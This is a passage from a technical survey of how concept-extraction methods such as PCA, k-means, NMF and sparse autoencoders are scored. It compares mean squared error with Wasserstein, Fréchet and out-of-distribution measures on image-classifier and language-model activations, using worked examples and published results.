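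A gap between the MSE and *W*₂² therefore requires both suboptimal codes and an encoder that reads different directions from those the decoder writes. In an extreme case, a single concept's encoder reads the second coordinate and its decoder writes to the first. The activation (1, 2) becomes (2, 0), and (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The squared errors are 5 and 2, so the MSE is 3.5. Pairing each activation with the other's reconstruction lowers the squared errors to 4 and 1, so *W*₂² is 2.5.

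Suboptimal codes are normal in practice. An SAE saves computation by finding each code with one pass through an encoder instead of a separate optimisation, but Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this pass may return a suboptimal code. The resulting loss is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear step and one simple nonlinearity cannot always reduce this gap to zero. Their proof assumes more concepts than dimensions, at least two concepts active at once, and conditions under which an ideal algorithm could recover the codes. The encoder cannot recover them all because its linear step produces only as many independent numbers as the activation has, which is too few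 to separate every combination of concepts.

The difference between MSE and *W*₂² is related to the amortisation gap but not identical to it. If some re-pairing lowers the squared error, the encoder could have achieved that lower error at the same sparsity by assigning the codes it already produced to different inputs. The difference therefore measures avoidable encoder error and gives no information about the quality of the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues describe a remedy that keeps the decoder and optimises the codes separately for each input. If that optimisation succeeds fully, the difference disappears.

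A modest sample will tend to understate the difference between the MSE and the distance between the distributions, because it offers fewer ways to re-pair activations with reconstructions. In high dimension, a researcher may find no re-pairing that lowers the error, even if the full distributions are closer than the MSE suggests.

### The distortion-perception trade-off

The theoretical case for testing distributions comes from image restoration, the task of recovering an image from a blurred or noisy copy. Researchers noticed that the most accurate methods often produced unnatural, blurry pictures. Blau and Michaeli proved that this is unavoidable in general. They call the average error between an original and its restoration *distortion*, and define *perceptual quality* by the distance between the distributions of restored and natural images.

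In the simplest example, a hidden value is −1, 0 or 1, and an observer sees it with normal noise added. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the three values, weighted by their probabilities given the observation. This average can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, unlike the hidden value. Choosing the most probable value instead avoids in-between estimates, but their distribution can still differ from that of the hidden value, because the observer never guesses 0 if −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0.

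Other measures of error do not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli prove that when the observation loses information and a measure has a single best estimator, an arbitrarily small change in the underlying probabilities can destroy any distribution match that this estimator achieves. They also prove, for most of the commonly used distances between distributions, that the smallest achievable distance never rises as the permitted error grows, and that the curve relating the two is convex. Near the low-error end of the curve, a slight reduction in error can therefore require a large increase in distance.

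In concept extraction, the codes correspond to the noisy observation, because the decoder receives nothing else. K-means gives the decoder only the identity of a cluster. A TopK SAE with 64 active concepts gives it 64 numbers and the identities of those concepts, while the layer may have thousands of dimensions. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) extends the trade-off to compression, which is a closer parallel because an extraction method also determines what to encode.

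Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error and *W*₂. Let *D*\* be the lowest MSE that any decoder can achieve from the codes, and *P*\* the *W*₂ distance between that decoder's reconstructions and the activations. If a decoder must bring the distance down to *P*, the lowest MSE it can achieve is

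*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)² for *P* ≤ *P*\*,

and *D*\* for any larger *P*. Nothing else about the distribution matters.

The formula follows from three facts. First, the best decoder returns the average activation for each code, so any other decoder's MSE is *D*\* plus the average squared distance between its output and the best reconstruction. Second, that added term is at least the squared *W*₂ distance between the two sets of outputs. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at least *P*\* − *P*, because the best reconstructions are *P*\* away from the activations and the new ones must be within *P* of them. Third, a weighted average reaches the bound. It combines the best reconstruction, with weight *P*/*P*\*, and the output of a decoder that has the lowest MSE among those that match the distribution exactly. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses the same formula and weighted average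 for image restoration.

In the earlier k-means example, the activations (2, 1) and (2, 3) share the reconstruction (2, 2), and (8, 1) and (8, 3) share (8, 2), so *D*\* and *P*\* are both 1. A decoder that instead returns one of the cluster's two activations at random matches the distribution exactly. It is right half the time and has a squared error of 4 otherwise, so its MSE is 2. Averaging each random choice with the cluster centre gives points such as (2, 1.5) and (2, 2.5), for which *W*₂ is 0.5 and the MSE is 1.25. These two decoders and the original one all lie on the curve 1 + (1 − *P*)².

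The lowest MSE possible with an exact match is *D*\* + *P*\*². Since *W*₂ ≤ RMSE, *P*\*² ≤ *D*\*, so requiring a match at most doubles the minimum MSE. Blau and Michaeli had shown that a decoder can always achieve a match at twice the minimum MSE by drawing at random from the activations that share a code. Freirich and colleagues show that a matching decoder with lower error often exists. They find that the MSE must double when the observation determines some directions perfectly and carries no information about the rest, a case they expect to be rare in image restoration.

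That case is common in concept extraction. It arises with PCA when the retained directions carry no information about the discarded ones, as with normally distributed activations. Converged k-means also incurs the full increase in error, because the nearest-point result gives *P*\*² = *D*\*, as in the example.

Matching the distribution can add far less error when the loss is spread evenly across coordinates. Suppose the activations are normal and the codes record every coordinate with some noise, so that the best reconstruction keeps 90% of each coordinate's variance. For a coordinate with variance 1, *D*\* is 0.1 and *P*\* is 1 − √0.9, or about 0.05. An exact match then requires an MSE of 0.1026, an increase of under 3%, and the decoder only has to multiply its output by about 1.05. Explained variance is also 90% in the k-means example, but there matching the distribution doubles the error.

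All of this is consistent with the earlier guarantee that *P*\* is at most √*D*\*, so the mismatch disappears as the error approaches zero. The trade-off concerns how a decoder should handle the error that remains.

### Should a decoder pay for realism?

One argument for the distribution test is that the head has only ever processed natural activations. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the codes cannot distinguish which. The decoder with the lowest squared error returns 5, a value the layer never produces, and the head may respond to it unpredictably. A decoder that returned 0 or 10 at random would at least give the head values it has processed before. This would raise the MSE from 25 to 50 but lower *W*₂ from 5 to 0.

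The random decoder has to invent the coordinate, which is a problem for this argument. Invented detail can be useful in a restored photograph, because a viewer may prefer a sharp picture to an accurate but blurry one. In an explanation, however, it hides what the concepts leave out. If they do not determine whether the coordinate is 0 or 10, the reconstruction still looks complete, and the head's response depends partly on a random choice. The value 5 is unnatural, but it adds no detail that the codes do not support.

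The concern about unnatural inputs is still reasonable, since the effect on the network's predictions may be what ultimately matters. But the distribution distance is only indirect evidence of that effect. It is computed without the head, and the swapped activations show that the head can produce entirely wrong outputs from natural inputs.

Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting both a measure of error and a measure of realism, rather than judging methods by realism alone. They count one algorithm as better than another only if it wins on both. When they plotted 16 algorithms for enlarging images on both measures, none had excellent scores on both, and among those closest to doing so, the algorithms with lower error looked less natural.

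Fel and colleagues similarly report a pointwise error and a distribution distance for concepts. When these two scores are plotted against each other, restoration algorithms can occupy a whole region, including points with high error and a close distribution match, but K-means, PCA and optimally fitted NMF cannot. If the axes were RMSE and the full *W*₂, the two scores would be equal for all three methods, so the second would add no information.

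### Which test separates more methods

When any of these three methods tie in MSE, they also tie in *W*₂. Changing the order of the Wasserstein distance, for example from *W*₂ to *W*₁, can change the ranking, but the change doesn't reflect any additional information about the distribution. Suppose method A has errors of length 1 and 1 on two inputs, and method B has errors of 0 and 1.5. Method A has the lower RMSE, 1 against 1.06, while method B has the lower average error, 0.75 against 1. If both methods choose nearest points, *W*₁ equals the average error length, so it also favours B, and the transport calculation is unnecessary.

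In Fel and colleagues' comparison, PCA had the lowest relative ℓ2 error on one of three networks, EfficientNetV2, but also the worst FID, slightly worse than that of k-means. If FID is the full *W*₁, as they define it, and the codes are optimal, it equals the average error length. The two rankings would then differ because FID averages lengths rather than squares, or because of how the scores are scaled and combined across classes, not because pointwise error missed a weakness in PCA. If their code instead averaged one-dimensional distances, FID would contain some separate information about individual coordinates.

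Outside this group of methods, a distribution distance can distinguish scattered errors from a systematic shift even when the pointwise error is the same. Suppose that activations have 100 independent, normal coordinates with standard deviation 1. One decoder adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate. Another shifts every activation by 1 in the same direction. Both have an MSE of 1. The noise barely widens the distribution, so *W*₂² is only about 0.0025 for the first decoder, whereas it is 1 for the second.

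Those figures describe the complete distributions. In a sample of 16,000 activations, a typical activation is about 11 units from its nearest neighbour, while the errors have a length of about 1. Pairing activations with different reconstructions would therefore not reduce the distance, so the full *W*₂² calculated from the sample would be about 1 for both decoders and would not distinguish them. The Fréchet distance would, because it compares means and covariances instead of matching individual points. It can therefore be more useful in high dimension, even though it is theoretically weaker.

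Two decoders can also have the same distribution distance but different pointwise errors. For example, a perfect decoder and one that swaps (1, 1) with (−1, −1) both have a distribution distance of 0, but their squared errors are 0 and 8. Each test can therefore separate decoders that the other can't. For the extraction methods with nearest-point codes, however, reconstructions with the same pointwise error of a given order also have the same full distribution distance of that order.

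### Which failures the distribution test can catch

Because *W*₂ never exceeds the RMSE, a distribution test cannot indicate a failure when the pointwise error, in the same units, is small. It can help identify the failure after the pointwise error has revealed one.

If both measures are large and nearly equal, pairing the reconstructions with different activations barely reduces the error, because the reconstructions as a set lie away from the activations. Lost variance, uniform shrinkage and a constant offset all have this effect. If the RMSE is large and the distribution distance is small, either the reconstructions resemble real activations but belong to the wrong inputs, as in the swap, or they contain scattered noise. With the full *W*₂, a small sample can hide this second pattern, as explained above.

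The distribution test also has no advantage when high explained variance hides the collapse of a minor coordinate. As with content variance, examining that coordinate separately lets both tests detect the loss.

Unlike pointwise error, the distribution test can be used to assess edited activations. When a researcher edits an activation, for instance by deleting a concept, there is usually no original that shows what the result should have been. Comparing the result with the unedited activation would count any effect of the edit as error. The researcher can instead compare a collection of edited activations with natural activations from inputs that lack the concept. The inputs must lack the concept because a successful deletion should move the activations away from the full distribution. A large distance from this reference could reveal unrealistic edits.

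## How concept-extraction methods are scored on image classifiers

Testing concepts by the distribution of reconstructed activations goes back to a 2023 experiment on image classifiers. Fel and colleagues used PCA, K-means and NMF to extract concepts from EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, and scored the results in five ways, including a distance they call FID.

### The experiment and its five scores

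The activations came from each network's second-to-last layer, which feeds a linear classifier. Fel and colleagues ran every method separately on each of ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class, and averaged the scores over the classes.

The 16,000 images are probably crops rather than whole photographs. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class (about 1.28 million across 1,000 classes), so each photograph would have to supply about 12 rows of *A*. CRAFT, which several of the same researchers developed, uses crops in this way. Crops of one photograph resemble each other, so the sample contains less independent information than 16,000 separate photographs would.

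The pointwise score is the *relative ℓ2* error. Fel and colleagues define *sparsity* as the share of non-zero codes, but they treat higher values as better and report 0.95 for K-means, which only makes sense as the share of zeros. The Kempner Institute's library also counts zeros in its sparsity function. A K-means code has exactly one non-zero entry, so 0.95 implies a dictionary of about 20 concepts.

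*Stability* measures whether a method finds the same concepts in different data. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from separate subsets of 1,000 images, matched them across subsets with the Hungarian algorithm, and compared each pair by cosine similarity. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose concept 1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two new concepts, and concept 2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1 to the same two. Pairing the closest two first leaves concept 2 with 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm gives pairs with similarities of 0.8 and 0.85 instead, for an average of 0.825. Lower stability scores are better in the 2023 experiment, so the published number is presumably one minus the average similarity.

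*FID* is a Wasserstein distance between the activations and the reconstructions. The *OOD* (out-of-distribution) score measures how plausible each reconstruction is by itself. It uses Deep-KNN, a method for detecting unusual inputs, to measure the distance from a reconstruction to the closest original activation, which may not be the one it reconstructs.

Each cell below gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

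| Score | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2 (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| FID (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
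| OOD (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

### What the results show

PCA has the lowest pointwise error on all three networks, as theory predicts, and K-means has the highest. Squaring the relative errors gives the share of the activations' squared length that each method loses. PCA loses 36%, 29% and 53% on the three networks, NMF loses only three or four percentage points more, and K-means loses up to 71%.

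The FID ranking varies by network. PCA is best on ResNet-50 and ties with NMF on MobileNetV2. On EfficientNetV2, PCA is worst, with a score of 0.47 against 0.46 for K-means and 0.38 for NMF. This is the only network on which FID reverses the pointwise ranking of PCA and NMF, so it provides most of the experiment's evidence that FID adds information to the pointwise scores. The published averages have no error bars, so a gap as small as the one between PCA and K-means means little.

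Fel and colleagues write that K-means collapses the distribution to a limited set of points, "resulting in low FID". They presumably mean a poor FID, since lower is better. But K-means has clearly the worst FID only on MobileNetV2, and it ties with NMF on ResNet-50.

The stability scores strongly favour K-means, partly because of how cosine similarity works. All the cluster centres of one class share that class's average activation. If that average has length 3 and two centres differ from it by steps of length 1, perpendicular to the average and to each other, their cosine similarity is still 0.9. PCA usually subtracts the average first, so the average doesn't raise its scores. PCA directions also have no natural sign, because *v* and −*v* describe the same axis, and a comparison that ignores this can count a perfectly reproduced direction as a complete mismatch. PCA may still be the least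 stable method, since directions with similar variance can rotate from one sample to another, but the scores probably exaggerate the difference.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance, and they use it for the rest of their paper. The results support a modest version of this conclusion, since NMF is usually second or tied for first. How much that matters depends on the weight given to each score, and none of the five scores measures whether people can understand the concepts.

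### Full distance or coordinate average?

Fel and colleagues define FID as the full *W*₁, but their numbers fit a coordinate-wise average better. This suggests that they computed the average instead, though only a rerun could confirm this.

The EfficientNetV2 result is hard to explain if the scores are full *W*₁ distances. For PCA and optimally fitted NMF, the full *W*₁ equals the average length of the errors, so the averages would be 0.47 for PCA and 0.38 for NMF. Root mean squared error is never smaller than the average error length, so PCA's would be at least 0.47. NMF's cannot be smaller than PCA's for the same number of concepts, so it would also be at least 0.47. NMF's error lengths would then need a standard deviation of at least √(0.47² − 0.38²) = 0.28, or 73% of their average, which is a very wide spread even though some images are harder to rebuild than others.

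When the distribution score is averaged over coordinates, a method can easily have a larger pointwise error but a better distribution score. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 0, 0, 2 and 2. One method rebuilds them as −1, 1, 1 and 3, with an MSE of 1 and a *W*₁ of 1. Another rebuilds them as 0, 2, 0 and 2, with an MSE of 2 and a *W*₁ of 0. PCA may have done worse than NMF because it can produce negative values, which neither NMF nor the layer can.

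The size of the numbers also suggests that PCA's error of 0.17 on ResNet-50 is an average over the 2,048 coordinates. If 0.17 were the average length of the errors, a relative error of 0.54 would imply activations with a length of only about 0.3, or 0.007 per coordinate. If it is an average over coordinates, the errors have a length of at least 7.7 and the activations have a length of at least 14, or about 0.3 per coordinate, which is much closer to what this layer usually produces. This comparison assumes that the researchers did not rescale the activations first.

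The OOD scores provide another check, because the average distance from a reconstruction to its closest activation cannot exceed the full *W*₁ in the same units. Every coupling pairs each reconstruction with activations that are at least as far away as the closest one. PCA's OOD score on EfficientNetV2 is 2.44, about five times its FID, so the two scores cannot both be plain distances between whole vectors. The coordinate-average reading does not fully explain the scores either. It would put PCA's reconstructions on ResNet-50 at least 7.7 units from the originals but only 0.36 units from the closest activation, so the OOD score probably has its own scale.

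If FID is an average over coordinates, the EfficientNetV2 result shows that PCA distorted the values of individual coordinates more than NMF did, but not that NMF better preserved how the coordinates vary together.

### Plausible reconstructions can match poorly

Fel and colleagues present FID and the OOD score as complementary. To see why, suppose four inputs give the activations 0, 2, 4 and 6.

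| Reconstructions | Average distance to the closest activation | *W*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every reconstruction in the first row is a real activation, but the set is too uniform. The second row has the right spread, but none of its values occurs among the real activations. K-means resembles the first row because it replaces 16,000 activations with about 20 centres, each fairly close to a real activation. The OOD score cannot detect this loss of spread because it is calculated by comparing each reconstruction with the real activations, without testing whether every activation has a reconstruction nearby.

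In high dimension, an average can get a lower OOD score than a real activation, which means it is rated as more plausible. In the earlier example with 2,048 independent coordinates, a new real activation is about 60 units from its nearest neighbour in a sample of 16,000, but the mean is only about 42 units from the activation closest to it. K-means centres are also averages, so their scores may be low for the same reason. Researchers could check for this effect by computing the OOD score of held-out real activations and seeing whether the reconstructions score much lower.

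Roberts and colleagues still use both scores, but to judge edited activations rather than plain reconstructions. On their picture collages, removing a concept from the activation gave a lower OOD score than hiding part of the image for all six networks. For ResNet, editing scored 0.86 and the different ways of hiding scored 1.26 to 2.08. Editing also did better on *W*₁, although it tied with blurring to two decimal places on one network, DINOv3.

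### Archetypal SAEs and a different OOD score

The stability problem that Fel and colleagues found in PCA turned out to be serious in SAEs, which the 2023 comparison did not score. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues addressed it by requiring each concept to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. An ordinary SAE can place a concept anywhere in activation space. Using every activation would take too much computation, so the researchers first reduced the data to 32,000 K-means centres. A relaxed version adds a small learned offset to each concept, with a cap on the offset's length.

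The comparison covers six methods on the image network DINOv2, each with 2,000 concepts and about 90% of its codes equal to zero. Stability here is the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, which allows signs to flip, and higher values are better.

| Method | Explained variance | Stability (higher is better) | OOD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
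| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructs almost as well as the best ordinary SAE and is nearly as stable as Convex-NMF.

These stability scores come from runs with different random seeds on the same data, whereas the 2023 scores came from different subsets of images. Exact PCA involves no randomness, so it would get a perfect score in a test that changes only the seed. Interpreto's *dictionary metrics* also match concepts with the Hungarian algorithm, and the example in its documentation varies the seed.

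The OOD score has changed more fundamentally. In 2023 it measured how far each reconstruction was from a real activation. In *Archetypal SAE* it measures how far each concept is from the most similar real activation, calculated as one minus their cosine similarity and averaged over the concepts. The score therefore tests the dictionary rather than the reconstructions. Archetypal SAEs build their concepts from real activations, so a good score is partly a result of their design.

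A correct concept can also score badly under the new definition if it never occurs alone. Suppose every activation contains equal amounts of two perpendicular concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each concept has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the activations, which gives an OOD score of 0.29. The direction (1, 1) would get a better score of 0, although it merges the two concepts.

To test recovery more directly, the researchers made collages from sets of 9 to 20 known objects, four to an image, and checked whether the activity of a single concept could indicate each object's presence. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 0.95 for the archetypal SAE, 0.81 for TopK and 0.77 for K-means. Some of this accuracy doesn't reflect recovery, because with 20 equally common objects, a concept that never became active would be right 80% of the time. But the archetypal SAE's lead is large, and was similar on the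 three other networks.

None of the ten scores in the paper's main comparison of methods measures a distance between distributions.

### Concepts in fragments

Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction should not be the main criterion for judging SAEs. They studied a failure they call fragmentation, in which an SAE splits one visual concept among several dictionary entries. For example, an entry for grass may be active in only some patches of a lawn, while other entries account for the rest.

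Their remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. A penalty encourages the first part to resemble the codes of neighbouring patches, and the second captures local details such as edges. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 activations from ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects and regions. Three scores formed the core of the evaluation:

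- Explained variance measures reconstruction.
- Normalised F1 measures how well the best single concept for each class picks out the labelled patches. F1 combines the share of active patches that are correct with the share of correct patches that are active. The researchers divide it by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the same activations.
- Region coherence compares the codes of patches in the same region with those of patches in different regions, at equal distances in the image.

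With TopK and 16 active concepts per patch, SPATIAL-SAE reduced explained variance from 70.4% to 52.4% but raised normalised F1 from 57.5 to 65.4 and region coherence from 15.5 to 25.9. In ordinary TopK SAEs, raising the number of active concepts from 8 to 256 increased explained variance from 61.1% to 91.2% but lowered normalised F1 from 58.0 to 48.0.

A distribution distance between patch activations and their reconstructions would not have detected fragmentation. The researchers prove that the usual SAE objective stays the same if the patches are shuffled along with their codes. The pointwise error and any Wasserstein or Fréchet distance between the activations and reconstructions also stay the same, because they do not depend on where each patch came from. Detecting fragmentation requires examining the codes and their positions, so region coherence adds information that neither the distribution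 distance nor the pointwise error can provide.

F1 depends on the labels, however, so a method gets no credit for finding a concept that people did not annotate, such as a dog's shadow, even if the network uses it.

### Do newer papers report a distribution score?

The distribution score is still used mainly in software and to evaluate edits. Interpreto and the Kempner Institute's library both offer a version, and Roberts and colleagues apply one to edited activations. *Archetypal SAE* does not use it in its main comparisons, and Mencattini and colleagues do not include it in their three-part evaluation.

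Other recent work compares the network's outputs instead. *FACE* (2025) presents a version of NMF that also penalises changes in the network's predicted probabilities. On MobileNetV2, its reconstructions preserved those probabilities better than CRAFT's and ICE's did, although their MSE was slightly higher. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) list eight faithfulness measures from seven extraction methods. All eight are based on the network's outputs, and no two methods use the same measure. Kumar and Ahuja found no earlier work that compared the measures.

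For the three methods in the 2023 experiment, the full distance repeats the pointwise error, so leaving it out loses little information. Leaving it out could matter more for SAEs.

### The layer

Fel and colleagues also applied their 2023 scores to the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50. The last block generally scored best, which they took as support for the common practice of extracting concepts late in the network.

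Some of this trend could come from the scores themselves. FID and the 2023 OOD score depend on the scale of the activations, and the relative ℓ2 error depends on their average. Networks tend to give images of the same class similar activations in their last layer, which can make that average large relative to the spread around it. If the spread is 1 and the average has length 1, a method that always returns the average has a relative error of 0.71. If the average has length 3, the error falls to 0.32, although the method still doesn't distinguish one image from another. Dividing each score by the score for always returning the average, as for comparisons between networks, would make the layers easier to compare.

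### The dataset

A distribution of activations depends on the images used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed how much explanations can also depend on the choice of images. They used two collections of labelled images, ADE20K and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18 scene classifier. One technique, which labels individual neurons with the concepts that activate them, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. Neuron 239, for instance, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

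They also learned two directions for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. Each direction identified its concept well within its own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. These techniques learn from labelled examples, so the effect may not be the same size for PCA or SAEs. The researchers recommend using images similar to the network's training images.

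The choice of images can also change a reconstruction score, even if the dictionary stays the same. Suppose a layer produces a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −10 for one class and 10 for another. K-means with two clusters reconstructs each activation as −10 or 10. Over both classes together, it explains 99% of the variance, and its *W*₁ is 8% of the *W*₁ from always returning the overall average. Within either class, it always returns the class average, so it explains none of the variance and its *W*₁ is no better than that of the class average.

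The 2023 experiment analysed one class at a time, while *Archetypal SAE* trained on all of ImageNet, so their reconstruction scores are not comparable. A dictionary trained on many classes can score well on both kinds of test mostly by separating the classes. Scoring each class separately would show whether the dictionary also captures differences between images in the same class.

### The number of concepts

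Adding a concept to a K-means, PCA or NMF dictionary cannot increase the lowest achievable error, because the method can leave the new concept unused. The full distribution distance of the same order falls as this error falls. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes therefore favours the larger one on both tests.

Comparing methods with the same number of concepts isn't fair either, because some use more of those concepts to describe each activation. With about 20 concepts, K-means assigns each activation to one, while PCA gives a number for every concept. Judging by the sparsity scores, NMF used about 6 concepts per activation on EfficientNetV2 and 11 on ResNet-50. PCA's lower error is partly due to the extra numbers it uses. Mencattini and colleagues make the comparison fairer by matching both the dictionary size and the number of active concepts.

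Even a matched comparison may hold only at the dictionary size tested. *Archetypal SAE* also measured the similarity between the direction that ConvNeXt's final layer uses for each class and the closest concept. With 512 concepts, a TopK SAE scored higher than the relaxed archetypal SAE with the largest offset, 0.17 to 0.12. With 32,000 concepts, TopK still scored 0.17, but the archetypal SAE scored 0.56.

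The number of concepts also affects how edits score. On photographs of clothing, Roberts and colleagues found that a dictionary needed about 200 or more concepts before removing one disturbed the distribution less than hiding pixels did. They attribute this to larger dictionaries having finer concepts. Removing a finer concept changes the activation less, so a lower distance may simply mean that the edit was smaller.

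Kumar and Ahuja criticise earlier work for choosing the number of concepts arbitrarily, and they propose choosing it by how well a linear combination of the concepts predicts the network's outputs. People can handle far fewer concepts than any of these scores would allow. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32.

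## Distribution tests on language-model activations

Researchers have used distribution distances on language models to compare SAE reconstructions with artificial activations and to check whether edited activations still resemble natural ones. Several of these studies also measured how the network responds, which gives some evidence on whether a distribution match affects later layers.

### Activations generated from noise

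In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (February 2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues trained diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, to produce artificial activations for the language models Llama 1B and Llama 8B. They trained the diffusion models on one billion activations from a middle layer, collected by running web text through the language model. They left out activations at the marker that starts each text, which are often extreme.

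Training mixes a real activation *a* with random noise ε:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*ε, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The diffusion model receives *z* and *t* and learns to predict ε − *a*, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at *t* = 1 and moves against the predicted direction until *t* = 0. For example, if *a* is 3, ε is −1 and *t* is 0.5, then *z* is 1 and the direction is −4. Subtracting 0.5 × (−4) from *z* recovers the activation, 3. In practice, the prediction is an average over the many activations that could have produced the same *z*, so the method takes many small steps and makes a new prediction at each one.

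Luo and colleagues generated activations in 1,000 steps and compared 50,000 of them with real ones using Fréchet distance, which depends only on means and covariances. They made the same comparison for reconstructions from one existing SAE per language model. They used the distance between two sets of real activations as the sampling floor.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
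|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated from noise | 0.53–0.68 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The range for Llama 1B covers four diffusion models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, and the largest did best.

The generated activations contain no information about any input, yet they match the real distribution better than the SAE reconstructions do. A low Fréchet distance therefore cannot show that a set of activations preserves the network's information about its inputs. This ranking is expected given the trade-off between error and distribution match, since SAEs are trained to reduce error, while the diffusion model learns the distribution itself.

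The gap between SAE reconstructions and generated activations is much narrower for Llama 8B than for Llama 1B. For Llama 8B, the reconstructions score 2.7 times the floor and the generated activations 2.3 times. For Llama 1B, the ratios are 9 and 2.4 to 3.1. With only one SAE per model, the cause could be the SAE or the language model. The ratios also depend on whether the distances are squared, as they are in FID. If they are squared, the reconstructions for Llama 1B are about three times as far away as the floor in unsquared distance.

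Ratios to the floor are nevertheless easier to compare across networks than raw distances. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained the same kind of diffusion model for two networks that process proteins instead of text. The networks have 320 and 1,280 numbers per activation. Their Fréchet distances were 3.88 and 1,227 respectively, but their ratios to the floor were 4.06 and 3.86. Such ratios are comparable only at the same sample size, because a larger sample lowers the floor without removing any real difference between the distributions.

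### Whether the samples are comparable

The rows of the Llama table use samples slightly differently. According to the accompanying dataset, *Llama Frechet Distance Reference Activations*, each real activation comes from a random position in a different document. The floor compares separate samples of training and validation activations. The generated activations are also independent of the real ones they are compared with.

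The SAE instead reconstructed training activations. A perfect SAE would score 0 if these were the same activations that served as the reference, and about 0.22 if they were different ones. An SAE might therefore be able to score below the floor, but neither case puts it at a disadvantage, so the choice of activations does not explain its worse result.

Other differences favour the diffusion models. Their training text came from FineWeb, the same collection used for the reference activations, while the SAEs came from other developers. The diffusion models also have at least five times as many parameters as the SAEs for Llama 1B and more than three times as many for Llama 8B.

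A plot of the two directions of greatest variance can fail to show the mismatch. In such a plot, the SAE reconstructions for Llama 8B were hard to tell apart from real activations, and so were activations generated in as few as 20 steps.

### Denoising real activations

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues started from real activations. They mixed each one with an equal share of noise, removed the noise with the diffusion model in 20 steps, and put the result back into Llama 8B. Doing this for every token except special markers in 2,048 text sequences raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for SAE reconstructions. On a version of Llama 8B trained to follow instructions, the increases were 0.0860 and 0.2224.

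Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE did worse because its reconstructions are less like natural activations. The experiment does not establish this, because the two methods may also have kept different amounts of information. An SAE reconstructs an activation from a limited number of codes, whereas a noisy activation still contains some information about every coordinate. If the coordinates were independent and normal, adding noise with the same variance as the signal would leave half the signal's variance unexplained. But if 100 coordinates all had the same value, averaging them would leave only 1% unexplained. Activation coordinates are correlated, so denoising may recover much of the original.

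A better test would choose the amount of noise that gives the same pointwise error as the SAE, then compare the losses. The paper gives neither a pointwise error nor a Fréchet distance for the denoised activations. The distance of 5.93 is for activations generated from pure noise. Replacing the real activations with these would leave later layers with no information about the text.

Experiments on edited activations give more direct evidence that realism can help. *Steering* adds a concept's direction to the activations to change what the model writes, but strong steering often makes the text repetitive. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B along 500 SAE directions and used another language model to grade the text. Denoising the steered activations made the text more fluent for the same strength of concept.

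Hinjos and Urcelay found that this correction made activations more typical partly by changing their content. They measured how unusual an activation was by the diffusion model's prediction error. Strong steering raised the error from 0.87 to 1.74, and one round of denoising lowered it to 0.94. But when they repeatedly rewrote parts of proteins without steering, denoising made the proteins 1.77 standard deviations more hydrophobic than those rewritten without it. The shift was almost the same size for proteins that started out hydrophilic and those that started out hydrophobic. The improvement in typicality also didn't last. When the finished proteins were run through the network again, their activations were no more typical than those of proteins rewritten without denoising.

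### How GPT-2 responds to artificial activations

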